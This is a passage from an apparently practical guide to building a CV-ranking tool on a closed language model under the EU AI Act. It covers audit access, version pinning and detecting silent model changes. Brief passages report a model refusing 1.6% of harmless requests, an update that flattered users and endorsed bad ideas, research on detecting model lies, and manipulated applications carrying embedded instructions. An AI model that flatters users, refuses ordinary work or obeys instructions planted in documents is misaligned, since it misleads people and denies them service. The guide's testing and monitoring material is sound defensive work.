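This limit is one reason some researchers reject testing from outside as a basis for serious audits. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* when outside auditors of leading closed models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs. They argued that auditors also need white-box access, to the weights and internal computations, and "outside-the-box" access, to documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

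They argue that a model accepts so many possible inputs that testers must guess which ones matter, and that these guesses bias the result. They also argue that an outside tester can't examine the model separately from the filters around it, and that a repair may remove only the symptom of a fault because outside tests seldom reveal the cause. They add that testers can't guarantee anything about a system from a finite number of queries without further assumptions.

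Casper and colleagues gave the example of a model that panders to its users' political views. To show that a model doesn't do this, a black-box tester can only collect cases in which it did not pander. If a tester with white-box access found no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal computations, the evidence would be much stronger. The same would be true when testing whether the ranking tool uses an applicant's age. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet analysed large models this thoroughly, so access to the weights would not have guaranteed the result either.

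Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, partly because its results reflect how a system behaves in practice. This helps an integrator, because a test through the firm's normal account covers whatever hidden instructions, filters and serving software its customers will get, which a test on the weights alone would miss.

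Work from 2026 has mostly shifted to what each kind of access is good for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) repeats that sampling can't efficiently cover the possible inputs, and proposes levels of access for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often still get only API access, at the developer's discretion, and predicts that deeper access will matter more as black-box analysis reaches its limits.

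In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the question by experiment. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into the audited model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The answer depended on the task:

- **Estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups.** More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
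- **Detecting whether a developer had returned the answer to a different input.** From the model's predictions alone, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It improved only with access to raw scores and internal layers.
- **Detecting lies by four large language models.** With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the auditor reached 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer it reached 0.92. On kinds of lie that it had not met in training, even an auditor with full access averaged only 0.67.

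The first two experiments used small artificial classifiers with five input features, which are far simpler than a language model reading CVs. Still, the results suggest that the firm should collect more labelled applications before it negotiates for access if it wants to measure differences between groups of applicants. They also suggest that more queries may not be enough to establish whether the API ran the firm's request through the model it paid for.

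An integrator also has more access than an outside auditor. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes a company that runs a third-party model as having grey-box access, because it holds the logs, prompts and configuration but not the weights. Casper and colleagues used "grey-box" for limited access to the model's internals, such as probabilities, so anyone using the term in a report should define it. The firm with the ranking tool can inspect and change everything in it except the model, which makes several safeguards possible.

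### Deliberate manipulation and the cybersecurity draft

After checking that its API terms allow this, the firm can ask security specialists to manipulate applications in a test account. The firm should compare each manipulated application's score with the original's. The result is the share of applications whose score the testers raised by, say, ten points or more. Giving the testers the full prompt makes the test stricter than most real attacks, since applicants don't normally have it. The result still depends on the testers' skill and the time they had, so the file should record both.

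European standards bodies are further along with cybersecurity than with robustness. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, prEN 18282, covers the attacks that Article 15(5) lists and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. It has a separate clause on threats to generative models, including large language models, and its definitions include instructions that an attacker embeds in documents for an AI system to process. The clause on testing covers what testers should assume an attacker knows, when to repeat tests and what counts as a pass.

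The draft standard's introduction includes a caveat that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. It also allows a provider that can't reasonably use a particular technique to use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. For example, an integrator can't inspect a closed model's training data for poisoning, so it might instead obtain a written statement from the model provider, test the finished tool and limit the damage a compromised model could do. It's uncertain whether an authority would accept this, because the draft has no legal effect yet.

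The public comment period for the draft standard prEN 18282 ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the draft's listing gives January 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that AI standards with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, the final text may stay close to the draft, so integrators can reasonably start working from it now.

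### Safeguards around the model

**Input checks** stop unsuitable applications before they reach the model. The software can detect the language, reject files that are too long, and flag a CV if the extracted text differs from what a person would see on the page. It should also send each application in a separate call, so that a manipulated CV can't affect other applicants' scores. A person should review flagged applications, since a strange file often comes from an old word processor rather than bad intent.

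**Output validation** checks that the reply is a whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else. The firm can also ask the model to quote the CV passage that supports each criterion, and have the software check that the passage exists. These checks catch malformed replies and some invented quotes, but they would not catch a score of 58 for an excellent applicant.

**Fallback rules** determine what happens when a check fails. The tool might try twice more and then pass the application to the recruiter unranked. It should log each attempt and accept the first valid score, not the highest. The firm should also check who ends up in the unranked group, because refusals could affect some applicants much more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the requests in the study by Kelly and colleagues, although the questions were harmless. A model might similarly refuse CVs that mention work at a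 sexual health clinic.

AESIA recommends that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is in doubt, and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe period. For the ranking tool, the trigger might be more than 5% invalid replies in an hour. In its promotion example, AESIA suggests estimating the missing part of an employee's evaluation from colleagues with complete records, and showing the result in an alternative list. Using this method for job applicants would be risky, because the estimate could reproduce existing differences between groups.

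**Repeated calls** reduce variation. In the example of 100 applications, taking the majority answer from three calls would cut the error rate for the 36 wavering applications from 16.7% to 7.4%, if the calls are independent. Overall accuracy would rise from 90% to about 93%, at three times the cost. The four applications that the tool always gets wrong would stay wrong.

**Human review** can catch those, but only if recruiters see them. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications won't notice that the best applicant is in position 80. The tool should add some randomly chosen low-scoring applications to the recruiter's list. If recruiters review 59 of these and find no serious errors, the error rate among low scores is probably below 5%, by the calculation above.

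**A second model** from another company can take over during an outage, and Article 15(4) lists technical redundancy as a way to achieve robustness. The firm has to test the backup as thoroughly as the main model. It should also rescore every applicant for a vacancy when it switches, because a score of 70 may not mean the same thing from both models.

The second model can also check the first, and the tool can send disagreements to a person. Suppose each model misjudges 10 applications in 100. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18 applications and make the same mistake on one. If they shared half their errors, they would disagree on 10 and make the same mistake on five, which would not go to a person. Kelly and colleagues found that different models' failures tend to concentrate on the same questions, and in one group 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The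 firm should measure how much the two models' errors overlap on its own test set before it relies on a second model.

Together, these safeguards can meet most of the duty to tolerate faults, because the integrator controls how its software reacts to an outage or an unreadable reply. They can also reduce variation in scores and show recruiters the variation that remains. They mainly limit the damage from manipulation, and they do little about a flaw in the training data beyond giving the integrator a chance to notice its effects.

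The Act doesn't settle whether "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(4) covers the choice of model. An integrator will want the phrase to mean as resilient as possible with the closed model it chose, but an authority could ask why the firm didn't use one that gave steadier scores or allowed closer inspection. The firm should therefore test at least one alternative model and record why it preferred the one it uses.

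## Fix the model version

The firm's accuracy and robustness results apply to one model version with one prompt and one set of settings. The firm controls the prompt and most of the settings, but the model version depends on both the model name it sends with each request and what the provider runs under that name.

### What a model name covers

An alias is designed to switch from one model to another. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, according to its API changelog (Google, 2026). A firm that used this alias could have declared accuracy figures for one model in April and scored applicants with another in June, without changing its own code. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it moves such an alias, and recommends a specific stable model for most products.

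A snapshot is meant to stay the same. Its name often ends in a date, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but many newer names have none. Anthropic put dates in its model names up to Claude Opus 4.5 and then stopped, so Claude Opus 5.5 is claude-opus-5-5. A customer can no longer tell an alias from a snapshot by its name, and should ask the model provider which it is.

Even a true snapshot holds only part of the service still:

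| What can change | Does a snapshot fix it? | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| The version that a name points to | Yes, until the model provider retires or redirects it | Use the snapshot's name |
| The weights | It should | Ask for a written commitment |
| Hidden instructions | No general promise | Ask for notice of changes |
| Safety filters | No general promise | Count refusals |
| Numerical precision and serving software | Rarely promised | Repeat tests |
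| Default settings, such as the amount of reasoning | Not reliably | Send every setting explicitly |
| The settings that the API accepts | No, they also depend on the API version | Fix the API version too |

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud, makes the strongest commitment. It states that the weights and APIs of generally available models are fixed, and that security patches to the serving software don't affect outputs. Google makes a weaker commitment, saying that its stable models "usually don't change". The retirement policies of OpenAI and Anthropic cover how long a model stays available, but not what else may change in the meantime.

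Settings have become harder to fix. Firms used to reduce random variation by setting a control called temperature to zero. Google deprecated that control in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from its 21 October 2026 API version, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models already reject any temperature other than the default. A firm that moves its ranking tool to one of these models has to use repeated calls instead.

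The firm can still choose how much a model reasons before it answers. It should specify this setting in every request, because the model provider could lower the default, and some models do much worse when they reason less.

### The study that started the worry

Public concern about changing models goes back to July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

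Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected within days that the test design had produced much of the drop. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "composite", so the first scored very high and the second very low, though neither was reliably working out the answer. In the programming test, the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running as it stood. The researchers who ran the test had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

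Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The behaviour had changed, but by less than the first figures suggested. A change in behaviour is not always a loss of ability, but that distinction matters less to an integrator than it did to the critics. If the ranking tool's software accepts only a bare number and the new version returns "Score: 72", the tool fails just as it would if the model had become worse at judging CVs.

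The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side. A customer who had fixed their model version to the March snapshot would have seen none of these changes until OpenAI retired that snapshot.

### What has gone wrong since

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, and users complained publicly within days. OpenAI first changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, then began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. In May, it acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model slightly off before release, but that it had given more weight to good results from tests and user trials. A firm that called a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API should have been unaffected.

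In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems overlapped for several weeks, and none involved new weights. From 5 August, the systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 25 August, a wrong configuration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault, which appeared after engineers rewrote code to fix a numerical precision problem, sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Customers noticed the decline before Anthropic did. The company's tests missed it, and at first the company had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation. Anthropic had largely fixed the faults by mid-September.

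In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the ranking tool had scored 1,000 applications in that hour, the wrong servers might have handled about 160 of them. This could have happened even if the firm had used the dated model name.

In April 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in 03-25. On 6 May it announced that the name would point to a newer version. In June it redirected the name again, to the stable release, and in December it shut the name down. For almost seven months, a name with a March date led to a model that Google had built later.

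Google has redirected requests for generally available models as well as previews. On 8 October 2026 it began to route requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash was eight weeks old, and its introductory price was due to run until the end of December. Google's changelog has no earlier warning, although Google may have emailed customers. An integrator that had chosen Gemini 3.7 Flash as a fixed version would have received scores from a model it had never tested, without any error message.

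On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two dated versions of GPT-4o and automatically upgraded customers on its regional "Standard" service to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not previously been available on that service in any region, so customers could test it before the upgrade only through another type of deployment. Microsoft had published the schedule in advance, but a firm that ignored the notices would have moved from one generation of models to the next overnight.

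### What the companies promise

The same model can come with different terms depending on where the firm buys it. Model companies sell their models directly and through clouds such as Azure, Google Cloud and Bedrock, which is run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Bedrock has had two sets of rules since September. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models that arrived before 7 September 2026, and its *Model lifecycle* covers newer ones.

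In the table below, the lifetimes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are calculated from the release and shutdown dates the companies list for text models. The terms for Azure and Google Cloud date from May 2026, Google's definitions of its model names from July, and the rest from October to December.

| Route | Fixed versions | Notice before retirement | Lifetime | What happens at the end | Extra time |
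|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated names, alongside undated ones | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | About 12 to 29 months | Requests fail | Sometimes, by buying dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | Dated names for older models, undated for newer ones | 60 days | 12 to 25 months | Requests fail | None listed |
| Google, direct | Stable names, usually undated | 2 weeks for previews | 8 weeks to 16 months | Requests fail or go to a newer model | Past users keep Gemini 2.5 "until further notice" |
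| Google Cloud | Stable names, some with version numbers | Date announced once a successor is out | 12 to 16 months | Requests fail | A scheme for some older models |
| Microsoft Azure | A version chosen for each deployment | 60 days, but the date is known from launch | 18 months, shorter for some partners' models | Automatic upgrade, unless the customer switches it off | None |
| AWS Bedrock | Names with a version | 6 months, or 45 days for some newer models | At least 12 months for older models; see the model card for newer ones | Requests fail | By private arrangement; older models may cost more in their last months |

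Azure upgrades deployed models automatically by default, according to Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, so a firm that needs a fixed version has to change this setting. A customer can choose to upgrade whenever Microsoft sets a new default version, only when the current version retires, or never. With the last option, the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes the default version, and lets customers switch back until the old version retires.

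The companies' own records include exceptions to these promises. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the six months promised in its policy. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't say whether either applies. AWS moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its final "legacy" stage in London on 10 October and listed 13 November as its end date, although that stage is supposed to last at least six months. Google gave 11 days' notice before replacing its Gemini 3 Pro preview in March, instead of the promised two weeks.

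A provider can also postpone a published retirement date. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* (2026) record that it changed the retirement dates of its Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October 2026. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user later asked on Google's forum why one of these models had a date of 20 October on Google Cloud and no shutdown date on Google's direct API. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, another customer reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October, but that the recommended replacements did not seem to be available for processing in Canada. An employer that requires its applicants' data to stay in one country could have the same problem.

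### Model lifetimes and hiring contracts

Suppose a retail chain signs a three-year contract for the ranking tool. The firm needs three months after a model's release to test it and put it into use, and it stops using each model a month before retirement. If models last 18 months, the firm can use each one for 14 months, so it will need three models and two changes over the contract. With models that last 12 months, it gets eight months from each and needs five models.

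A firm therefore cannot fix a version for the life of such a contract. Fixing it still lets the firm test the successor first and choose when to switch, though the notice period limits how much time it has. In June 2025, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3 with about six months' notice. Every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. That is enough time to run an existing test set on a new model, but tight if the results are poor and the firm has to rewrite its prompt, label more applications or look for another supplier.

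The firm must also keep its technical documentation for ten years, far longer than any of these models stays available. An authority that questions the 87% accuracy figure in 2032 won't be able to repeat the test. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again "at some point", but the firm can't plan around that. The firm should save the model's raw answers from every test run, since they will be the only evidence left of what the model did.

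### Alias or snapshot, direct or through a cloud

The ranking tool should use a snapshot, even though an alias would give the firm improvements without any work and keep its requests from suddenly failing when a model retires. The firm's declared accuracy applies to the version it tested, and a model that is better on average may still be worse at German CVs. The firm can use an alias for testing, by running its reference test set against it every week, away from real applicants, to learn early how the likely successor behaves.

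The firm should also prefer a route on which requests to a retired model fail instead of being redirected to another model. An error triggers the fallback rules, so applications reach the recruiter unranked and somebody investigates, whereas a redirect produces plausible scores without raising an alarm. If the model provider does redirect requests, the firm's software can compare the model name in each reply with the name it expects, and stop ranking if they differ. This check works only if the API returns the name of the model that actually answered, so the firm should ask whether it does.

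Whether a model version stays available longer through a cloud platform or a direct contract depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own API on 30 November 2026 but stays on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, possibly at a higher price from January. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, by contrast, left Azure's Standard service in March 2026, while OpenAI will keep it until January 2027. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November, more than five weeks after Google began redirecting requests for it on the direct API.

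On the published terms, Azure with automatic upgrades switched off suits the ranking tool best. The firm knows the retirement date from the model's launch and can put it in the instructions for use. Azure's main drawbacks are that Microsoft allows no extensions and can retire a model early over security or compliance problems. Microsoft is also a reseller, so it may know less about the model than the developer does. OpenAI's direct API is a close second because of its six-month notice, although the GPT-4o case shows that the firm shouldn't rely on the full six months. The firm has to run its accuracy and robustness tests on the platform it chooses, because each platform may use its own serving software and filters.

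Some of the terms could catch a small firm out:

- **Idle accounts.** On Bedrock, a customer may lose access to a model in its legacy stage after 15 days without use. A backup model that the tool calls only during outages could disappear this way, so the firm should send it a few test requests every week.
- **Late starters.** Azure closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch, and it counts each subscription separately. If the firm wants a separate subscription for testing, it should deploy the model there early.
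- **Prompts and tests stored with the supplier.** OpenAI scheduled both its stored prompts and its evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. The firm should keep its prompt, test set and test software on its own systems.

Microsoft advises customers to name an owner for every model in use, document its upgrade policy, track its retirement date and keep a tested fallback available. For a firm with one product, this takes perhaps an hour a month. Some of it can be automated, since OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS let software look up a model's status, and OpenAI and Microsoft also provide the shutdown date.

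For each call, the tool should record:

- the time, the platform and the region
- the model name it requested and the name that came back
- the request's identification number, which the model provider needs to trace a fault
- the API version and every setting, including those left at their defaults
- the version of the prompt, the job description and the firm's own software
- a digital fingerprint of the text extracted from the CV
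- the token counts, because a different count for identical text is a cheap sign that something has changed
- the complete reply, including refusals and, where available, log probabilities

The fingerprint lets the firm confirm later which text it scored without keeping a second copy of the CV in its logs. The Act requires the firm to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, but a rejected applicant may complain after that, so the firm should keep them longer if data protection law allows. If an applicant asks in March why the tool gave a score of 41 on 20 October, and the log holds only the model name the firm requested, the firm may identify the wrong model.

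## Watch for changes nobody announced

Choosing a dated version of a model doesn't rule out changes in the system that runs it. The server faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025 could also affect customers who had chosen a dated version, and Anthropic's own tests missed them. The firm with the ranking tool therefore has to be able to detect such changes from the answers it receives.

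Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies. The amount of monitoring depends on the risks, and the provider must set out its approach in a plan within the technical documentation. For a tool built on a closed model, the plan needs two kinds of evidence. The firm can send the model the same inputs repeatedly to see whether its behaviour has changed. It can also check the tool's results on real applications to see whether employers and applicants are still getting what the firm promised.

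### What model providers disclose

A provider's changelog may leave out changes that affect a model's results. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how fairness audits of hosted models go out of date, compared repeated test results with the companies' documents. The documents included dates for new and retired versions, but not for changes in how a company serves an unchanged model. Results for gpt-4.1 and claude-fable-5-1 were consistent with such serving changes, but the documents didn't contain enough information to confirm or rule them out.

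OpenAI's API has offered a more detailed clue, a code called system_fingerprint that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether customers could use it as an alarm. From March to May 2026 they sent one unchanging prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each. The steadiest name, a dated GPT-4o snapshot, returned 37 different codes, and gpt-4.1 returned 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's answers. An alarm that went off whenever the code changed would sound almost constantly, although a new code doesn't prove that the answers changed. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

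### Two samples and the ordinary difference between them

The same request can produce different answers, so one odd answer does not prove that the model has changed. Every detection method therefore compares two samples of output, collected before and after a possible change with the same inputs and settings, and tests whether they differ by more than two samples from an unchanged model would.

The firm first has to measure how much two samples from the same model ordinarily differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, which checks that the measured change between the two samples is about zero. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice with known shares of harmful content, and found that the smallest shift the test could detect was a few percentage points. A customer of a closed model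 can't alter the weights, but it can imitate a known change by rewording its prompt slightly or by calling a neighbouring version. If the test misses that change, a result of "no change detected" is weak evidence that the model has stayed the same.

Some models normally change their answers much more often than others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers to identical prompts sent days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna, run with a lot of deliberate randomness, gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time within two weeks. That rate seems to be normal for Luna but would be alarming for Haiku.

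A dramatic change in test results does not always mean that the model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 with a dated GPT-4o snapshot, which found a strong effect. In June the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers checked their procedure and the model name, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. They may be right, but exact zeros can also come from software that no longer reads the replies properly. Testing a second model on both dates would have helped to distinguish these causes, and the firm should include such a control in its own monitoring.

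### Rerunning a benchmark

The most direct way to detect an unannounced change is for the firm to rerun its existing reference test set, which has known answers. It sends the 1,000 applications again and compares each new score with the stored one.

A check for unannounced changes should compare individual outcomes as well as overall accuracy. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simpler statistic for updates, the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions. Suppose that two runs of the unchanged tool put 16 of the 1,000 applications on different sides of the pass line. That number would vary by chance by about 4 either way, so a limit of 28 allows for three times the usual variation. One week, 45 applications change sides, which exceeds the limit. Accuracy barely changes, because 23 of them go from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right,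 leaving 869 correct judgments instead of 870.

A rerun can also find no strong evidence of a change. In August 2026, *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) repeated 164 programming tasks that it had first run on a dated GPT-5.4 snapshot in April and May. The outcome was the same on 97.6% of the tasks, better on one and worse on three.

The drawback of frequent testing is its cost. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimated that asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions once an hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. They also mention a public project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. These sums are small for a company with one product, but applications are much longer than algebra questions, and rerunning a large test set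 every hour would cost too much.

### Model equality testing

A benchmark reduces each answer to right or wrong and discards the rest. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts themselves, so their method needs no correct answers. To test whether an API has changed over time, a customer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, collect ten answers to each and store them.
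2. Later, collect ten new answers to each prompt with the same settings.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, position by position, and count how many characters match.
4. Calculate the distance between the samples: the average match within the old sample, plus the average match within the new one, minus twice the average match between old and new.
5. Shuffle all the answers, split them at random into two groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.

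If answers match at 60% of positions within the old sample, 62% within the new one and 55% across the two, the distance is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. Step 5, a permutation test, checks whether that is larger than chance would usually produce. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so shuffling them should make no systematic difference to the distance. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and an unchanged model would rarely produce a distance this large.

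The test caught a median of 77.4% of the cases in which the researchers had stored the weights at lower precision or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), with a 5% false alarm rate. They then compared 31 commercial endpoints, each one model at one company's API, with the Llama weights that Meta had published. Eleven served something different, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A customer of a closed model has no published weights to compare with, so it has to compare new answers with ones it stored earlier.

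The method is worse at detecting small changes and needs a lot of text. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed a related method that sends 800 very short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence from successive rounds. On a model they hosted themselves, it detected a new version, new serving software or lower precision in the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a small change in temperature. In one live case, the endpoint's provider, Parasail, confirmed that the change came from switching hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

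### Log probability tracking

Where the API returns log probabilities, one short request gives far more information than the answer alone. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team sends the letter "x" and asks for one output token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the team averages them.

For each token *i* in the lists, let *a*ᵢ be its average log probability in the old sample and *b*ᵢ its average in the new one. If the lists contain *n* different tokens, the test statistic is

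S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose three tokens appear, with old averages of −0.22, −2.00 and −3.10 and new averages of −0.36, −1.60 and −3.00. The absolute differences are 0.14, 0.40 and 0.10, so S = 0.64 / 3 ≈ 0.21. When a token is missing from one response's list, the method assigns it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test on the pooled responses then gives the p-value, as in model equality testing.

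Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding noise. Log probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights. The algebra benchmark reliably detected deletions only when they reached about 6% of the weights, and model equality testing only when they reached half. Log probability tracking with one request an hour costs $0.14 a year.

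### 189 endpoints over four months

The same team then used the method to monitor 189 commercial API endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses, and the combined monitoring time across endpoints was 42.8 years.

| Company | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years observed, all endpoints together | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
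| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **All** | **37** | **189** | **42.8** | **0.86** |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints at seven companies. Two of them appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint, so there were probably 35 separate events. The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

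Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies host these models, each with its own software and its own ways of saving money. Of the three changes to closed models, one affected xAI's Grok 4, and the other two were apparently the two on Azure, at least one of which affected GPT-4o.

Finding no changes for OpenAI is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out occasional ones. If changes occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in 6.9 years is e^(−6.9r). This falls to 5% at *r* = 3.0 / 6.9, or about 0.43, so the data are still consistent with up to roughly 0.4 changes a year on each endpoint, or slightly more than one over a three-year hiring contract.

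The team also set a very strict alarm. It compared each day's average with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations. Factory quality control typically uses three. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the alarm would have ignored the example above, where S was 0.21. The strict threshold kept false alarms down when nobody could check whether an endpoint had really changed, so the endpoints may have changed more often than the table shows.

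Two changes in 1.6 years on Azure don't establish that Azure is less stable than OpenAI. If the two services had the same underlying rate of change, the chance that both changes would fall on Azure is (1.6 / 8.5)², or about 3.5%. This suggests a difference, but there were only four endpoints, and a single upgrade of Microsoft's software could have caused both changes. The firm should still monitor the ranking tool as closely on Azure as anywhere else, even though Microsoft makes the firmest written promise about fixed weights.

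### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the likelier token, so a tiny change in the model can make it return the same one of the two every time.

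The customer sends many random one-token prompts three times each at zero temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most of the APIs tested, finding one such prompt took fewer than 1,500 requests. The customer then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to learn their normal answers, and from then on sends each of the five three times per round. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, it gives three identical answers 25% of the time. All five prompts would do this in the same round only about once in 1,000 rounds, so when it happens the model has probably changed.

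| Method | What it compares | Yearly cost of one round per hour | Score on altered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Whether each answer is right | $332 | 0.878 |
| Model equality testing | The text of 25 answers | $146 | 0.670 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Border inputs | The first token | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an altered model triggers a stronger signal than the original. The last figure comes from a later, larger set of altered models, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. All costs assume GPT-4.1 prices.

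In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was confirmed in Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on 29 January 2026.

The method is poorly suited to the newest closed models. It depends on setting the temperature to zero, which Anthropic's recent models reject and Google has deprecated. It also requires access to the first token the model generates, so it failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints where the API hid the model's reasoning. An integrator using a reasoning model from a large supplier will often face both problems.

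### When a reseller stands in between

All these methods compare an endpoint with its own past, which doesn't help a customer who suspects that a reseller never supplied the right model. *KBF* (2026) notes that a reseller may also route requests in so many ways that the customer can't build a stable history. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers and found GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 endpoints whose answers differed from those from the official endpoints.

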